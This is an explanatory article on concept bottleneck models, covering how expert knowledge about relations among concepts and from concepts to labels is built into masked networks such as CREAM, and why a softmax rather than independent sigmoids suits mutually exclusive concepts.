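# Expert structure in concept bottleneck models: relations among concepts and from concepts to labels

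## Concept bottleneck models and the structure they leave out

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that makes predictions in two steps. It first predicts a set of concepts, which are properties that people have named in advance, such as whether a bird has a hooked beak or whether an X-ray shows a bone spur. It then predicts the final answer, called the label, from those concepts alone. A radiologist who doubts a CBM's grade for a knee can inspect and correct the predicted concepts, which she can't do with an ordinary image classifier because it goes straight from pixels to label.

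In 2009, Kumar and colleagues used human-named attributes as an intermediate step in face recognition, and Lampert and colleagues did the same for animals, but networks trained end to end soon overtook both in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the approach by showing how to turn any network trained end to end into a bottleneck model. One layer is resized to have one neuron per concept, and a training penalty pulls each neuron towards its concept. The present method originates with this model, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) still treats most concept-based models as variants of it. Work on expert structure aims to improve the simplest variant, which gives each concept a single score between 0 and 1.

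### Definition and concept labels

Write x for the input, c for the vector of k true concept values and y for the label. The concept predictor g maps the input to predicted concepts, ĉ = g(x), and the label predictor f maps those to a predicted label:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The input can affect the label only through ĉ, which is why the layer counts as a bottleneck.

Training requires triples (x, c, y), so someone must record the true concept values, or concept labels, for every training example. Once the model is in use, it predicts the concepts itself. For their medical experiment, Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of patients at risk of the disease. The label was the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity, and the ten concepts were findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Radiologists use these findings to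 assign the grade and had already recorded them, so the concept list took almost no extra work.

Few tasks come with concept labels. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, list the need for these labels among the main limitations of concept bottleneck models. They describe an alternative that takes concept names from a knowledge base, a list of common English words or a language model. CLIP, a model that places images and text in one vector space, then scores how strongly each concept is present in an image.

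The knee findings are graded, but most of the literature uses concepts that are either true or false. For such a concept, the network computes an unbounded score called a logit, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability. A soft model passes this probability to f, for example 0.83 for "has a long beak", while a hard model rounds it to 1 first. The sequential and joint bird classifiers of Koh and colleagues passed the raw logits to f instead, and *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) calls that design soft as well. Soft values keep the model's uncertainty but can allow leakage, in which the exact number carries information about the label that the concept itself does not contain. Some researchers prefer hard values for this reason.

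### Three ways to train

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from the input while f learns, separately, to predict the label from the true concepts. When the model is in use, f has to work from predicted concepts, which it has never seen. Sequential training removes that mismatch: g comes first, and f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising a weighted sum over the training examples n and the concepts j:

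min over f, g of Σₙ [ L_Y( f(g(x⁽ⁿ⁾)), y⁽ⁿ⁾ ) + λ Σⱼ L_Cⱼ( gⱼ(x⁽ⁿ⁾), cⱼ⁽ⁿ⁾ ) ]

Here L_Y measures the error on the label, L_Cⱼ measures the error on concept j, and λ > 0 sets the weight given to the concept errors. As λ approaches zero, the concept errors stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary network. As λ grows without limit, the scheme approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for the knees and λ = 0.01 for birds.

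Joint training lets the label error change the concepts, which can improve accuracy but can also pull a concept away from its meaning. In the knee experiments, the independent model did slightly worse than the other two without human help. It did best once the experimenters replaced all ten predicted concepts with their true values, because its f had been trained on true values. The same replacement slightly increased the error of a joint model with λ at only 0.01.

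### Interventions

An intervention replaces predicted concept values with true ones at test time. Suppose the model reports a bone spur and predicts severe arthritis, but the radiologist sees that the spur is an artefact of the image. She sets "bone spur" to absent, and f computes a new grade from the edited concepts. She doesn't need to retrain the model or edit the image. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that if the radiologist has already seen a spur, she could also enter it as a hint before the model processes the X-ray.

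Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, write the operation down exactly. If S is the set of concepts that the person corrects, the vector that reaches f has the entries

ĉᵢ⁽ˢ⁾ = cᵢ if i is in S, and ĉᵢ⁽ˢ⁾ = ĉᵢ otherwise.

The second half of this definition matters most for what follows: every concept outside S keeps the value that the model predicted.

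Where f reads logits, no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 1 or 0, so Koh and colleagues set the logit of a corrected concept to the 95th percentile of its training values for "true" and to the 5th for "false". An intervention changes a value inside the model, not the patient's condition. In their example, swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve the predicted grade, though removing the swelling from the knee would not cure the arthritis.

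### Fashion-MNIST, CUB and CelebA

Fashion-MNIST shows the structure of concepts more clearly than the knee example does. This small dataset consists of 70,000 greyscale pictures of garments and accessories in ten classes. It does not include concepts, so Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, took eight from a published hierarchy of fashion items: two broad ones, Clothes and Goods, and six narrower ones below them.

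| Broad concept | Narrow concept | Classes (labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes | Tops | T-shirt, pullover, shirt |
| Clothes | Bottoms | Trouser |
| Clothes | Dresses | Dress |
| Clothes | Outers | Coat |
| Goods | Accessories | Bag |
| Goods | Shoes | Sandal, sneaker, ankle boot |

Clothes and Goods exclude each other. The six narrow concepts also exclude one another. Kalampalikis and colleagues treat these six as one group across both branches, because two separate groups would allow a picture to count as both a top and a shoe. The eight concepts do not distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover or a sandal from a sneaker, so a second version of the dataset adds three season concepts, Summer, Winter and Mild Seasons. These also exclude one another and have no links to the garment concepts. The true values of all eleven concepts determine the class, so the set is complete.

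Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers annotated the photographs with 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the majority answer for that species and kept only the attributes present in at least ten species. This left 112 concepts, which fall into 27 mutually exclusive groups.

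CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, annotated with 40 facial attributes. Kalampalikis and colleagues use seven of these attributes, including "High Cheekbones" and "Narrow Eyes", as concepts to predict an eighth, "Smiling", which is the label.

### Each concept on its own

The plain model makes two assumptions about its concepts, and the first is that it can predict them separately. Vandenhirtz and colleagues state it as conditional independence: given the input x, concept i carries no information about concept j, for every pair of different concepts. Nobody has to write this into the code, because it follows from the loss. The concept part of the loss is a sum with one term per concept, and when those terms are the usual cross-entropies, minimising the sum is the same as fitting

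P(c | x) = P(c₁ | x) · P(c₂ | x) · … · P(c_k | x).

Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, list the assumption that concepts are independent of each other among the five most important limitations of supervised concept models. The model needs a weaker assumption, that concepts are independent given the picture. The scores for Clothes and Tops can rise and fall together across pictures without violating it, because both scores come from the same picture. The assumption can cause errors when a picture leaves concepts uncertain, but if the picture settles every concept, there is no uncertainty left for them to share.

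If a blurred picture could equally well show a folded shirt or a bag, a well-calibrated predictor gives Clothes 0.5 and Goods 0.5, which are both right individually. Multiplying them as if the concepts were independent gives a 25% probability that the item is both and a 25% probability that it is neither, when the true probability of each is zero. The eight concepts have 2⁸ = 256 combinations of true and false. The taxonomy permits six of these, but the plain model gives all 256 some probability. Because it is trained only on permitted combinations, it will mostly produce them on clear pictures, but nothing in its design rules out high scores for both Clothes and Goods on the same garment.

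Often the original data contained the missing relation, and preprocessing removed it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the standard step, which turns a property with k categories into k yes-or-no concepts, each with its own sigmoid. Tail colour in CUB, for example, has eleven possible values. After the conversion, the model predicts each value separately and can label the same tail both mostly black and mostly white. Sinha and Zhang suggest that independence may be a fair assumption for plainly visible attributes such as colour and is harder to defend for shape. That seems doubtful, because two colours of the same tail exclude each other about as firmly as Clothes and Goods do.

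The same assumption limits what a correction can achieve. Vandenhirtz and colleagues give the example of a yellow warbler, a bird that is yellow all over, for which the model has missed the concept "primary colour: yellow". If a user corrects this, the model's score for a yellow crown doesn't change, although anyone who knows birds would now expect one. In the clothing taxonomy, a correction can produce a contradiction. Suppose the model's scores for an ankle boot are Clothes 0.8, Goods 0.3, Tops 0.6 and Shoes 0.35, and the user sets Goods to 1. A person would infer that Clothes and Tops are false and that the item must be a shoe or an accessory. In the plain model, the Clothes and Tops scores stay the same, so f receives a description that fits no item in the dataset. The user has to correct those scores too, one by one.

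Koh and colleagues met this problem with the birds and solved it outside the model. They grouped concepts whose names began the same way, and assumed that a person asked about a wing would give its colour in one answer, which then overwrote the whole group. This is a sensible way to run the test, but it put the knowledge that a wing has one colour in the experimenters' procedure, while g still scored the colours separately.

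Each extra correction takes somebody's time. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that correlated concepts may need several corrections even when they reflect a single fact. It also describes an earlier experiment in which halving the label error took an average of 43 corrections when concepts were picked at random and 12 when a better rule was used to choose them.

Correcting only some of the concepts can make the label prediction worse. Verghese and colleagues call a correction harmful if it increases the expected label error. They find that training a model to do well when a person has corrected every concept does not reliably prevent this harm when the person has corrected only some. Their evidence comes mainly from models that have an additional, uninterpreted path to the label and whose concepts do not fully determine it, so it does not show that the harm would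 be as large in a plain model with a complete concept set. But partial correction is the normal case, since users will rarely check all 112 concepts.

### Every concept feeds every label

The plain model's second assumption is that f connects every concept to every label. The label predictor that Koh and colleagues used for birds is a single linear layer with 22,400 weights, one for each pairing of 112 concepts with 200 species. The same design for Fashion-MNIST, with eight concepts and ten classes, has 80 weights, although the taxonomy needs only ten links from concepts to classes, one for each class. "T-shirt", for instance, needs only a link from Tops.

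The other 70 weights can take any values that reduce the training error, so "Shoes" may count for or against "Pullover". Some of this is harmless, since a high score for "Shoes" is evidence against a pullover when the score for "Tops" is uncertain. But an explanation of the prediction then has eight terms where an expert would give one, and a user who wants to know which wrong concept caused a wrong label has eight to check. The extra connections also let f use concepts that should not affect the class.

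How many connections from concepts to labels an expert can remove depends on the subject. In CUB, Kalampalikis and colleagues leave all 112 concepts connected to all 200 species so that the model can make full use of the fine-grained attributes. They add structure only among the concepts.

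## From expert knowledge to a graph, and from a graph to a masked network

An expert can supply much of the structure that the plain model lacks. This knowledge takes several forms, and only some are easy to encode in a network's weights.

### What an expert can state

| Relation | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Nothing is both Clothes and Goods | At most one of the concepts is true |
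| Exhaustiveness | Every item is Clothes or Goods | At least one of the concepts is true |
| Subsumption | Every top is an item of clothing | If Tops is true, Clothes is true |
| Correlation | A bird that is mostly yellow often has a yellow crown | One concept changes the probability of the other |
| Causal direction | Loss of cartilage narrows the joint space in a knee | Changing the cause changes the effect, but not the reverse |
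| Logical rule | Clothing that is not bottoms, a dress or outerwear is a top | A formula over several concepts holds for every item |
| Relevance to a label | "Shoes" bears on "Sandal" but not on "Pullover" | The label may depend on this concept |

Exclusion, exhaustiveness and subsumption are short logical rules with no exceptions. In the clothing taxonomy, these three together rule out every impossible combination. Correlation is looser, so learning that a bird is yellow should raise the score for a yellow crown without making it certain. An American goldfinch, for example, is yellow with a black cap.

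Data often can't show which of two related concepts causes the other. Cartilage loss and a narrow joint space occur together in knee records whichever one causes the other, so someone who knows how the joint works has to supply the direction of the arrow. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) argue in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* that concept-based models ignore the causal mechanisms behind their data, and that this limits how well the models generalise to data unlike the training set and makes fairness constraints harder to impose.

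Relevance to a label is often the easiest relation for an expert to state, because she can do it by ruling out irrelevant concepts. She may not know how much each wing marking should count towards a species, but she can easily say that a shoe concept should not affect the score for a pullover.

### Permitting an influence and requiring one

Researchers who infer causal graphs from data already distinguish forbidden edges from required ones. In Tetrad, a program that searches data for such graphs, users enter their prior knowledge in a panel called the *Knowledge Box*. They can forbid an edge, require one, or sort the variables into tiers by time so that no edge runs from a later variable to an earlier one. If a medical dataset has five variables from a patient's youth and ten from old age, for example, sorting them into two tiers rules out fifty edges.

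A mask can express only the forbidden edges. It is a matrix of zeros and ones with the same shape as a matrix of network weights, and the network multiplies each weight by the matching entry. A zero permanently removes the connection, while a one leaves the weight to training, which may make it large, negative or close to zero. An expert can therefore use a mask to stop the evidence for Goods from affecting the score for Tops, but she can't use it to ensure that the evidence for Clothes affects that score.

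Most of the relations in the table need more than a mask. Subsumption requires that Clothes be true whenever Tops is true, yet a network whose mask connects the two can still give Tops 0.9 and Clothes 0.2. Exclusion, exhaustiveness and longer logical rules also restrict which values may occur together. A mask restricts only which numbers enter a calculation, so these relations need another mechanism to enforce them, such as a softmax over a group of concepts. A mask can also open a path between correlated concepts, but it can't set the sign or strength of the correlation. If the relation is causal, the mask can close the path from effect to cause. It fully captures only the knowledge that one thing must not affect another.

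Wrongly removing a connection also does more damage than wrongly keeping one. Training can shrink the weight of a connection that the task doesn't need, but it can't restore a needed connection that the expert removed, however much data there is. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, make the same point about pruning in general, that removing too many inputs can discard concepts that hold useful information. An expert who is unsure about a connection should probably keep it.

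### The matrices A_C and A_Y

The Concept Reasoning Model (CREAM) builds permitted influences into a CBM. Kalampalikis and colleagues released it in June 2025 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. The expert first draws a reasoning graph, whose nodes are the concepts and labels and whose edges show which nodes may influence which others. Two matrices then record the graph.

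With k concepts and m labels, A_C is a k × k matrix whose entry (i, j) is 1 if concept i may influence concept j, and 0 otherwise. Its diagonal entries are 1 because each concept may use its own evidence. A_Y is a k × m matrix whose entry (i, l) is 1 if concept i may influence label l.

For Clothes, Goods, Tops and Shoes, A_C is:

| From \ to | Clothes | Goods | Tops | Shoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
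| Clothes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Goods | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tops | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shoes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This matrix is asymmetric because, in the hierarchy, Clothes may influence Tops but not the reverse. The opposite direction would also be logical, since every top is clothing, whereas an item of clothing could fall under any of four narrower concepts. The direction from broad to narrow is a modeling choice that the taxonomy alone doesn't determine.

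If two concepts are correlated, such as "primary colour: yellow" and "crown colour: yellow", the expert sets both of their entries in A_C to 1, so that each may inform the other.

The zeros between Clothes and Goods only keep the evidence collected for Goods out of the score for Clothes. The two concepts are still strongly dependent, because they exclude each other, and CREAM handles this exclusion afterwards by applying a softmax to the group.

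A_Y for the same four concepts and four of the ten classes is:

| From \ to | T-shirt | Pullover | Sandal | Sneaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goods | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tops | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shoes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

T-shirt and Pullover have identical columns, and adding the season concepts makes it possible to distinguish them. With all eleven concepts, the taxonomy needs only 17 of the 121 entries in A_C (the diagonal and six links from a broad concept to a narrower one). If the expert also gives each top and each shoe a link from one season, A_Y has 16 ones among its 110 entries.

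Kalampalikis and colleagues also use A_C to describe earlier models as special cases. With eight concepts, the matrix has 56 entries off the diagonal, and the models differ in which of these are ones:

| Form of A_C | Ones off the diagonal | Type of model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity matrix | 0 | The plain CBM, which scores each concept separately |
| Full triangle | 28 | Autoregressive models, which predict concepts in a fixed order and let each depend on all earlier ones |
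| Directed graph without cycles | Up to 28 | Causal models such as that of De Felice and colleagues |
| All ones | 56 | Models that let every concept depend on every other, such as the stochastic CBM of Vandenhirtz and colleagues |

The matrix records which concepts may affect one another, but two models with the same matrix can still work quite differently. One important difference is that an autoregressive model usually passes on the values it has already predicted, while CREAM does not.

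### From the matrices to the weights

Like the plain model, CREAM begins with an image network that turns the picture into a list of numbers. A component called the splitter then gives each concept its own block of d numbers. These blocks, z₁ to z_k, are latent variables, meaning the network computes them internally and nobody has given them names or correct values. In the small example they are z_Clothes, z_Goods, z_Tops and z_Shoes.

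The next layer computes one score per concept from these blocks, and its mask is

M_C = A_Cᵀ ⊗ 1.

The transpose ᵀ swaps rows and columns, because each row of a weight matrix belongs to an output while each row of A_C belongs to the concept that does the influencing. The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product. Here 1 is a row of d ones, so the product simply repeats each entry of A_Cᵀ d times, once for every number in a block. With d = 2, the mask is:

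| Score for | z_Clothes | z_Goods | z_Tops | z_Shoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 1 1 | 0 0 | 0 0 | 0 0 |
| Goods | 0 0 | 1 1 | 0 0 | 0 0 |
| Tops | 1 1 | 0 0 | 1 1 | 0 0 |
| Shoes | 0 0 | 1 1 | 0 0 | 1 1 |

An unmasked layer of this size has 32 weights, and the mask keeps 12 of them. If W is the weight matrix, b a list of constants and ⊙ multiplication entry by entry, the concept logits are

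s = (W ⊙ M_C) z + b.

For Tops, this comes down to

s_Tops = w₁ · z_Clothes + w₂ · z_Tops + b_Tops,

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights that survive in that row. The blocks for Goods and Shoes have dropped out of the sum. A sigmoid, or a softmax for an exclusive group, turns the logits into the predicted concepts ĉ.

The label layer works the same way, except that each concept contributes a single number. The mask for its connections from the concepts, M_Y, is therefore A_Y with rows and columns swapped. In the layer's simplest form, the score for "T-shirt" is one weight times ĉ_Tops plus a constant. CREAM can also have a side-channel, which supplies information from outside the concepts for predicting the label.

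### Masks for several layers

One masked layer can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, so a designer may want to add hidden layers between the latent variables and the concepts, or between the concepts and the labels. Masking only one of the layers can still allow influences that the expert ruled out. For example, if a hidden unit combines z_Clothes and z_Tops, and the next layer connects that unit to Clothes, then the evidence for Tops affects Clothes even though the expert had forbidden it.

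*Structured Neural Networks for Density Estimation and Causal Inference* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for closing such detours. The method chooses one mask per layer so that the product of the masks has zeros exactly where the expert's matrix does. Each entry of the product counts the paths from an input to an output. Where the count is zero, changing the input does not change the output, whatever weights the network learns.

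The four-concept example is small enough to work out by hand. Take one latent number per concept and four hidden units. The method of Chen and colleagues copies the rows of A_Cᵀ into the first mask, which gives the units these inputs:

- Unit 1 takes z_Clothes.
- Unit 2 takes z_Goods.
- Unit 3 takes z_Clothes and z_Tops.
- Unit 4 takes z_Goods and z_Shoes.

The method then connects each concept to every hidden unit whose inputs are all allowed for that concept. Clothes connects only to unit 1, because unit 3 also receives z_Tops. Tops connects to units 1 and 3. Multiplying the two masks gives Tops the row (2, 0, 1, 0), which means two paths from z_Clothes, one from z_Tops and none from the other two inputs.

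Many sets of masks satisfy the same graph. Chen and colleagues prefer those that keep the most connections because they hypothesize that a better-connected network can learn more. Finding the best set is computationally hard. Their exact solver needed too much computation above 20 variables, while the simple method ran almost instantly with thousands. The exact solutions kept more connections but had no clear advantage in accuracy, so the choice of masks seems to matter little.

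Chen and colleagues tested their networks on estimating the probability distribution of a set of variables, not on predicting concepts. They compared them with MADE, an earlier masked network that orders the variables and lets each depend on all those before it. The additional zeros in Chen and colleagues' networks helped most when data were scarce. For example, on images of the handwritten digits 0 and 2, letting each pixel depend only on a local neighbourhood worked better than letting it depend on all earlier pixels, and the advantage was larger in small samples.

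In another test, they trained normalizing flows, which are networks that turn random noise into realistic data, on 1,000 samples of 15 artificial variables. Building in the graph lowered one type of flow's test error from −1.85 to −4.01 (lower is better). It lowered another type's error from −3.09 to −3.55, but the 95% intervals overlapped.

These experiments are fair evidence that correct structure can make up for some missing data. They are weaker evidence for expert graphs in general, because the artificial tests gave the network the true graph, an assumption Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They also mention an earlier design in which a trainable parameter controls how strongly each variable depends on its parents. This softens the constraint and reduces the damage when the graph is partly wrong, which a mask of zeros and ones cannot do.

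### A child uses its parent's latent variable

CREAM computes the score for Tops from the latent blocks z_Clothes and z_Tops, not from ĉ_Clothes, the predicted value that a user sees. If the model displays "Clothes: 0.8", it does not use the 0.8 to calculate Tops, although both scores depend on z_Clothes.

This design allows two concepts to influence each other. If the predictions for "yellow crown" and "primary colour: yellow" each depended on the other, the model could not compute either one first. Latent variables avoid this circularity because the splitter produces all the blocks first and the next layer then computes every concept in one step.

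The drawback is that the graph describes the model's reasoning less literally than its arrows suggest. The arrow from Clothes to Tops means that the two decisions share some evidence, but a reader will probably assume that the model first decides whether the item is clothing and then uses the answer. If a user corrects ĉ_Clothes, z_Clothes stays the same, so the correction can't reach the score for Tops along that arrow. In the small A_Y matrix above, Clothes has no link to any label either, so ĉ_Clothes affects none of the class scores.

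The mask also does not control what a latent block contains. The splitter computes all the blocks from the same picture, and nothing in A_C prevents z_Tops from holding evidence about shoes. Chen and colleagues use input variables with fixed meanings, so a zero in their matrix rules out dependence on a specific quantity. In CREAM, a zero between Goods and Tops rules out dependence on the block labelled "Goods", but the block labelled "Tops" may contain the same evidence.

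The zeros in A_C hold for the logits but not for the final probabilities, because Tops and Shoes belong to the same exclusive group and share a softmax. A higher logit for Shoes therefore lowers the probability of Tops. Since the logit for Shoes depends on z_Goods, z_Goods also affects the probability of Tops. This is sensible, because strong evidence for a shoe should count against a top.

Kalampalikis and colleagues found that, in trained models, parent concepts had only a weak influence on their children. One might expect this if z_Tops already contains most of the evidence needed to predict Tops. A one in the matrix allows a parent to influence a child but does not guarantee that the influence will be strong.

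The zeros in A_Y are stricter, at least without a side-channel. The score for "T-shirt" depends on the picture only through ĉ_Tops. A soft value of ĉ_Tops may still leak some information about the label, but the model can't use the predicted value of Summer or Goods directly if the expert has removed those links.

Shorter lists of inputs also make the model easier to check. Barbiero and colleagues call a function interpretable to a user if the user would get the same result as the function from the same inputs. Verifying this completely means checking every combination of input values. With hard concepts, a label that depends on one concept has two combinations, and one that depends on eight has 256. A bird species in CUB depends on all 112 concepts, which gives 2¹¹² combinations, or about 5 × 10³³.

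A user of the plain bird model can inspect the weights of its single linear layer to see how each concept affects a label. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on CBMs, classifies CREAM's label predictor as a multilayer perceptron, a network with hidden layers. No single weight in such a network gives a concept's effect on a label, so CREAM has more to gain from a sparse A_Y than a linear model does. The survey's main table lists each model's type of label predictor but not which concepts each label may use, so it doesn't show whether an expert restricted those links.

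### Accuracy and training cost

On CUB, CREAM is much better than the plain model at predicting concepts and slightly worse at predicting species:

| Accuracy on CUB | Plain CBM | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 80.90% | 86.83% |
| Species | 73.76% | 72.90% |

Concept accuracy rises by 5.93 percentage points, which removes almost a third of the plain model's concept errors. Species accuracy falls by 0.86 points, or fewer than one photograph in a hundred. This looks like a good trade-off for someone who wants to inspect and correct the concepts.

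With 27 exclusive groups, at most 27 of the 112 concepts can be true of any bird. If concept accuracy counts each concept separately, a model that always answered "false" would be right for at least 85 of the 112, or 76%. The plain model is only about five points above that level, and CREAM is about eleven above it. Relative to that level, CREAM's advantage is larger than the raw percentages suggest, but the plain model is also a weak baseline.

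A_Y contains no zeros on this dataset, so the comparison provides little evidence about it. Any benefit from the expert's knowledge must come from the structure among the concepts, which includes both the mask and the softmax over exclusive groups. These accuracies don't show how much each contributes, but because parents influence their children so weakly, the softmax may well account for most of any benefit.

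Better concepts did not produce better species predictions. Leakage may be part of the reason, since the plain model's separate scores leave more room for it. If so, the plain model's small lead in species accuracy comes partly from the behaviour that expert structure is meant to prevent.

Masking the weights should add little computation to training. The designer computes the masks once, before training starts, and each masked layer then needs one extra multiplication per weight. Chen and colleagues contrast this with methods that mask the inputs, which need a separate pass through the network for every variable. For the 112 bird concepts, those methods would need 112 passes per photograph, while a weight-masked network needs one. Masking the weights doesn't automatically speed up training, since an ordinary implementation still stores the removed weights and multiplies them by zero.

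## Softmax, sigmoid and mutually exclusive concepts

A mask can't stop a model from scoring both Clothes and Goods highly, so CREAM applies a softmax to mutually exclusive concepts and a sigmoid to the rest. A designer who picks the wrong function builds into the model a false assumption about which concepts can be true together.

### Both functions on the same logits

Write exp(s) for e raised to the power s. The sigmoid uses a single logit:

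σ(s) = exp(s) / (1 + exp(s))

The softmax uses all the logits of a group, s₁ to s_k, and divides each exponential by their sum:

softmaxᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose a group has three concepts, A, B and C:

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | −1 | |
| Sigmoid | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.88 |
| Softmax | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 1 (before rounding) |

The sigmoids add up to more than 1 because each one answers a separate yes-or-no question. If the three events are independent, the probability of any combination is a product. For "A and nothing else" it is 0.88 × 0.27 × 0.73, or about 17%. Adding up the eight combinations gives:

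- none true: 2%
- exactly one true: 25%
- two or more true: 73%

If A, B and C are mutually exclusive, the sigmoids assign almost three quarters of the probability to combinations that can't occur, while the softmax assigns them none.

The difference also matters when combining outputs. In *United We Learn Better*, Shkodrani, Wang and colleagues (2021) compute the probability of a broad class from the probabilities of the narrower classes below it. With softmax outputs, they add these probabilities. With sigmoid outputs, the sum could exceed 1, so they compute the probability that at least one narrower class is true, which is 98% for A, B and C.

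A softmax over three concepts still outputs graded values, such as 0.71 rather than 1 for concept A. The label predictor receives these values, which can leak information about the label, though less than the outputs of separate sigmoids can.

### From sigmoids to softmax

The softmax is what remains of independent sigmoids once somebody rules out every combination except those with exactly one true concept. To see this, write a combination as a list of zeros and ones, c₁ to c_k. The sigmoid gives "true" the probability exp(s) / (1 + exp(s)) and "false" the probability 1 / (1 + exp(s)), so the product over all concepts is

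P(c) = exp(Σᵢ cᵢsᵢ) / Z, with Z = Πⱼ (1 + exp(sⱼ)).

If only concept i is true, the sum in the exponent shrinks to sᵢ, and

P(only i) = exp(sᵢ) / Z.

Adding these up over the group gives P(exactly one) = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) / Z. The conditional probability is the ratio of the two, in which Z cancels:

P(only i | exactly one) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

For concept A this is 0.173 / 0.245 = 0.71, as in the table.

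An expert who knows only that the concepts exclude one another has not ruled out that all of them are false. That combination has an exponent of zero, and exp(0) = 1, so keeping it adds a 1 to the denominator:

P(only i | at most one) = exp(sᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

The remaining probability, 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)), is the probability that none of the concepts is present. An ordinary softmax has no such remainder, so it assumes that exactly one concept is present, even if the expert only meant that at most one can be.

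A group can also be exhaustive without being exclusive. In that case the designer removes only the all-false combination, which divides each sigmoid by the probability that at least one concept is true. The same three logits then give four different answers, depending on what the expert knows:

| What the expert knows about the group | A | B | C | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (separate sigmoids) | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
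| At least one is true | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0 |
| At most one is true | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Exactly one is true (softmax) | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0 |

The last row applies to all three groups in Fashion-MNIST, because every picture shows either Clothes or Goods, one of the six narrower types and, in the extended version, one season.

### Cross-entropy and binary losses

Designers usually train a softmax with categorical cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true concept. For sigmoids, they add up one binary cross-entropy per concept. If A is the true concept in the example, the categorical loss is 0.35. The binary losses are 0.13 for A, 1.31 for B and 0.31 for C, which add up to 1.75.

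The gap of 1.40 equals −ln 0.245, where 0.245 is the probability that the sigmoids give to "exactly one". This holds for any group in which exactly one concept is true:

binary loss = categorical loss − ln P(exactly one)

Sigmoids can learn exclusion from labelled pictures because their loss has an extra term for each picture, which penalises probability on combinations with no true concept or with several. This term has the same form as the semantic loss, a method of training on logical rules. With a softmax the term is always zero, so from the first training step the model satisfies the rule that exactly one concept is true.

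The gradients also differ, although for both losses the slope with respect to a logit is the predicted value minus the true one. In the example, the slopes are −0.29, +0.26 and +0.04 for the softmax and −0.12, +0.73 and +0.27 for the sigmoids. The softmax slopes sum to zero, apart from rounding, because the softmax depends only on the differences between its logits, so raising A has the same effect as lowering B and C by the same amount. Each sigmoid's slope depends only on its own logit.

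In a large group, only one binary target is "true", and the many "false" targets can dominate the loss. This imbalance is extreme in object detection. Shkodrani and colleagues report that object detectors mostly use sigmoids with focal loss, a variant of binary cross-entropy that gives less weight to targets the model already predicts well.

Kalampalikis and colleagues compared the two functions directly on the eight-concept version of Fashion-MNIST, with no side-channel. They measured these concept accuracies:

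| Links from concepts to labels | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Every concept to every label | 96.38% | 98.53% |
| Only the expert's links | 99.04% | 99.07% |

With the expert's links in place, the choice between softmax and sigmoid made almost no difference. Garment pictures are mostly clear and the labels never contradict the rule that the concepts are mutually exclusive, so sigmoids learn it easily. When every concept was linked to every label, the softmax helped by about two points, though results varied by around one point between runs. In that setting, the softmax limits how far the label error can shift concept values away from their meaning.

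### What independent sigmoids can't represent

Training can't solve the problem for pictures that fit two exclusive concepts equally well. Let a and b be the sigmoid outputs for concepts A and B. Independence gives

P(only A) · P(only B) = a(1 − b) · (1 − a)b = ab · (1 − a)(1 − b) = P(both) · P(neither).

Suppose the model should put half the probability on "only A" and half on "only B". The product of these two probabilities is ¼. With independent sigmoids, it would have to equal the product of the probabilities of "both" and "neither", which is 0 because no probability is left for either, so sigmoids can't produce this split. If they give the two options equal probability, each gets at most 25%, as with the blurred picture of a shirt or a bag. A softmax with two equal logits gives each option 50%.

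This limitation became the subject of a dispute in neurosymbolic learning, where a neural network recognises symbols and a logical program or rule operates on them. The symbols are much like concepts but are usually unlabelled. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a traffic light whose red and green lamps are never on together. If a network learns from this rule alone, training minimises P(red) · P(green), which reaches zero only when P(red) or P(green) is zero. The network becomes certain that one particular lamp is off, although the rule gives no reason to choose that lamp over the other.

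They prove that, in general, independent outputs satisfy a rule with certainty only if some of them are fixed at 0 or 1 and those values alone guarantee the rule.

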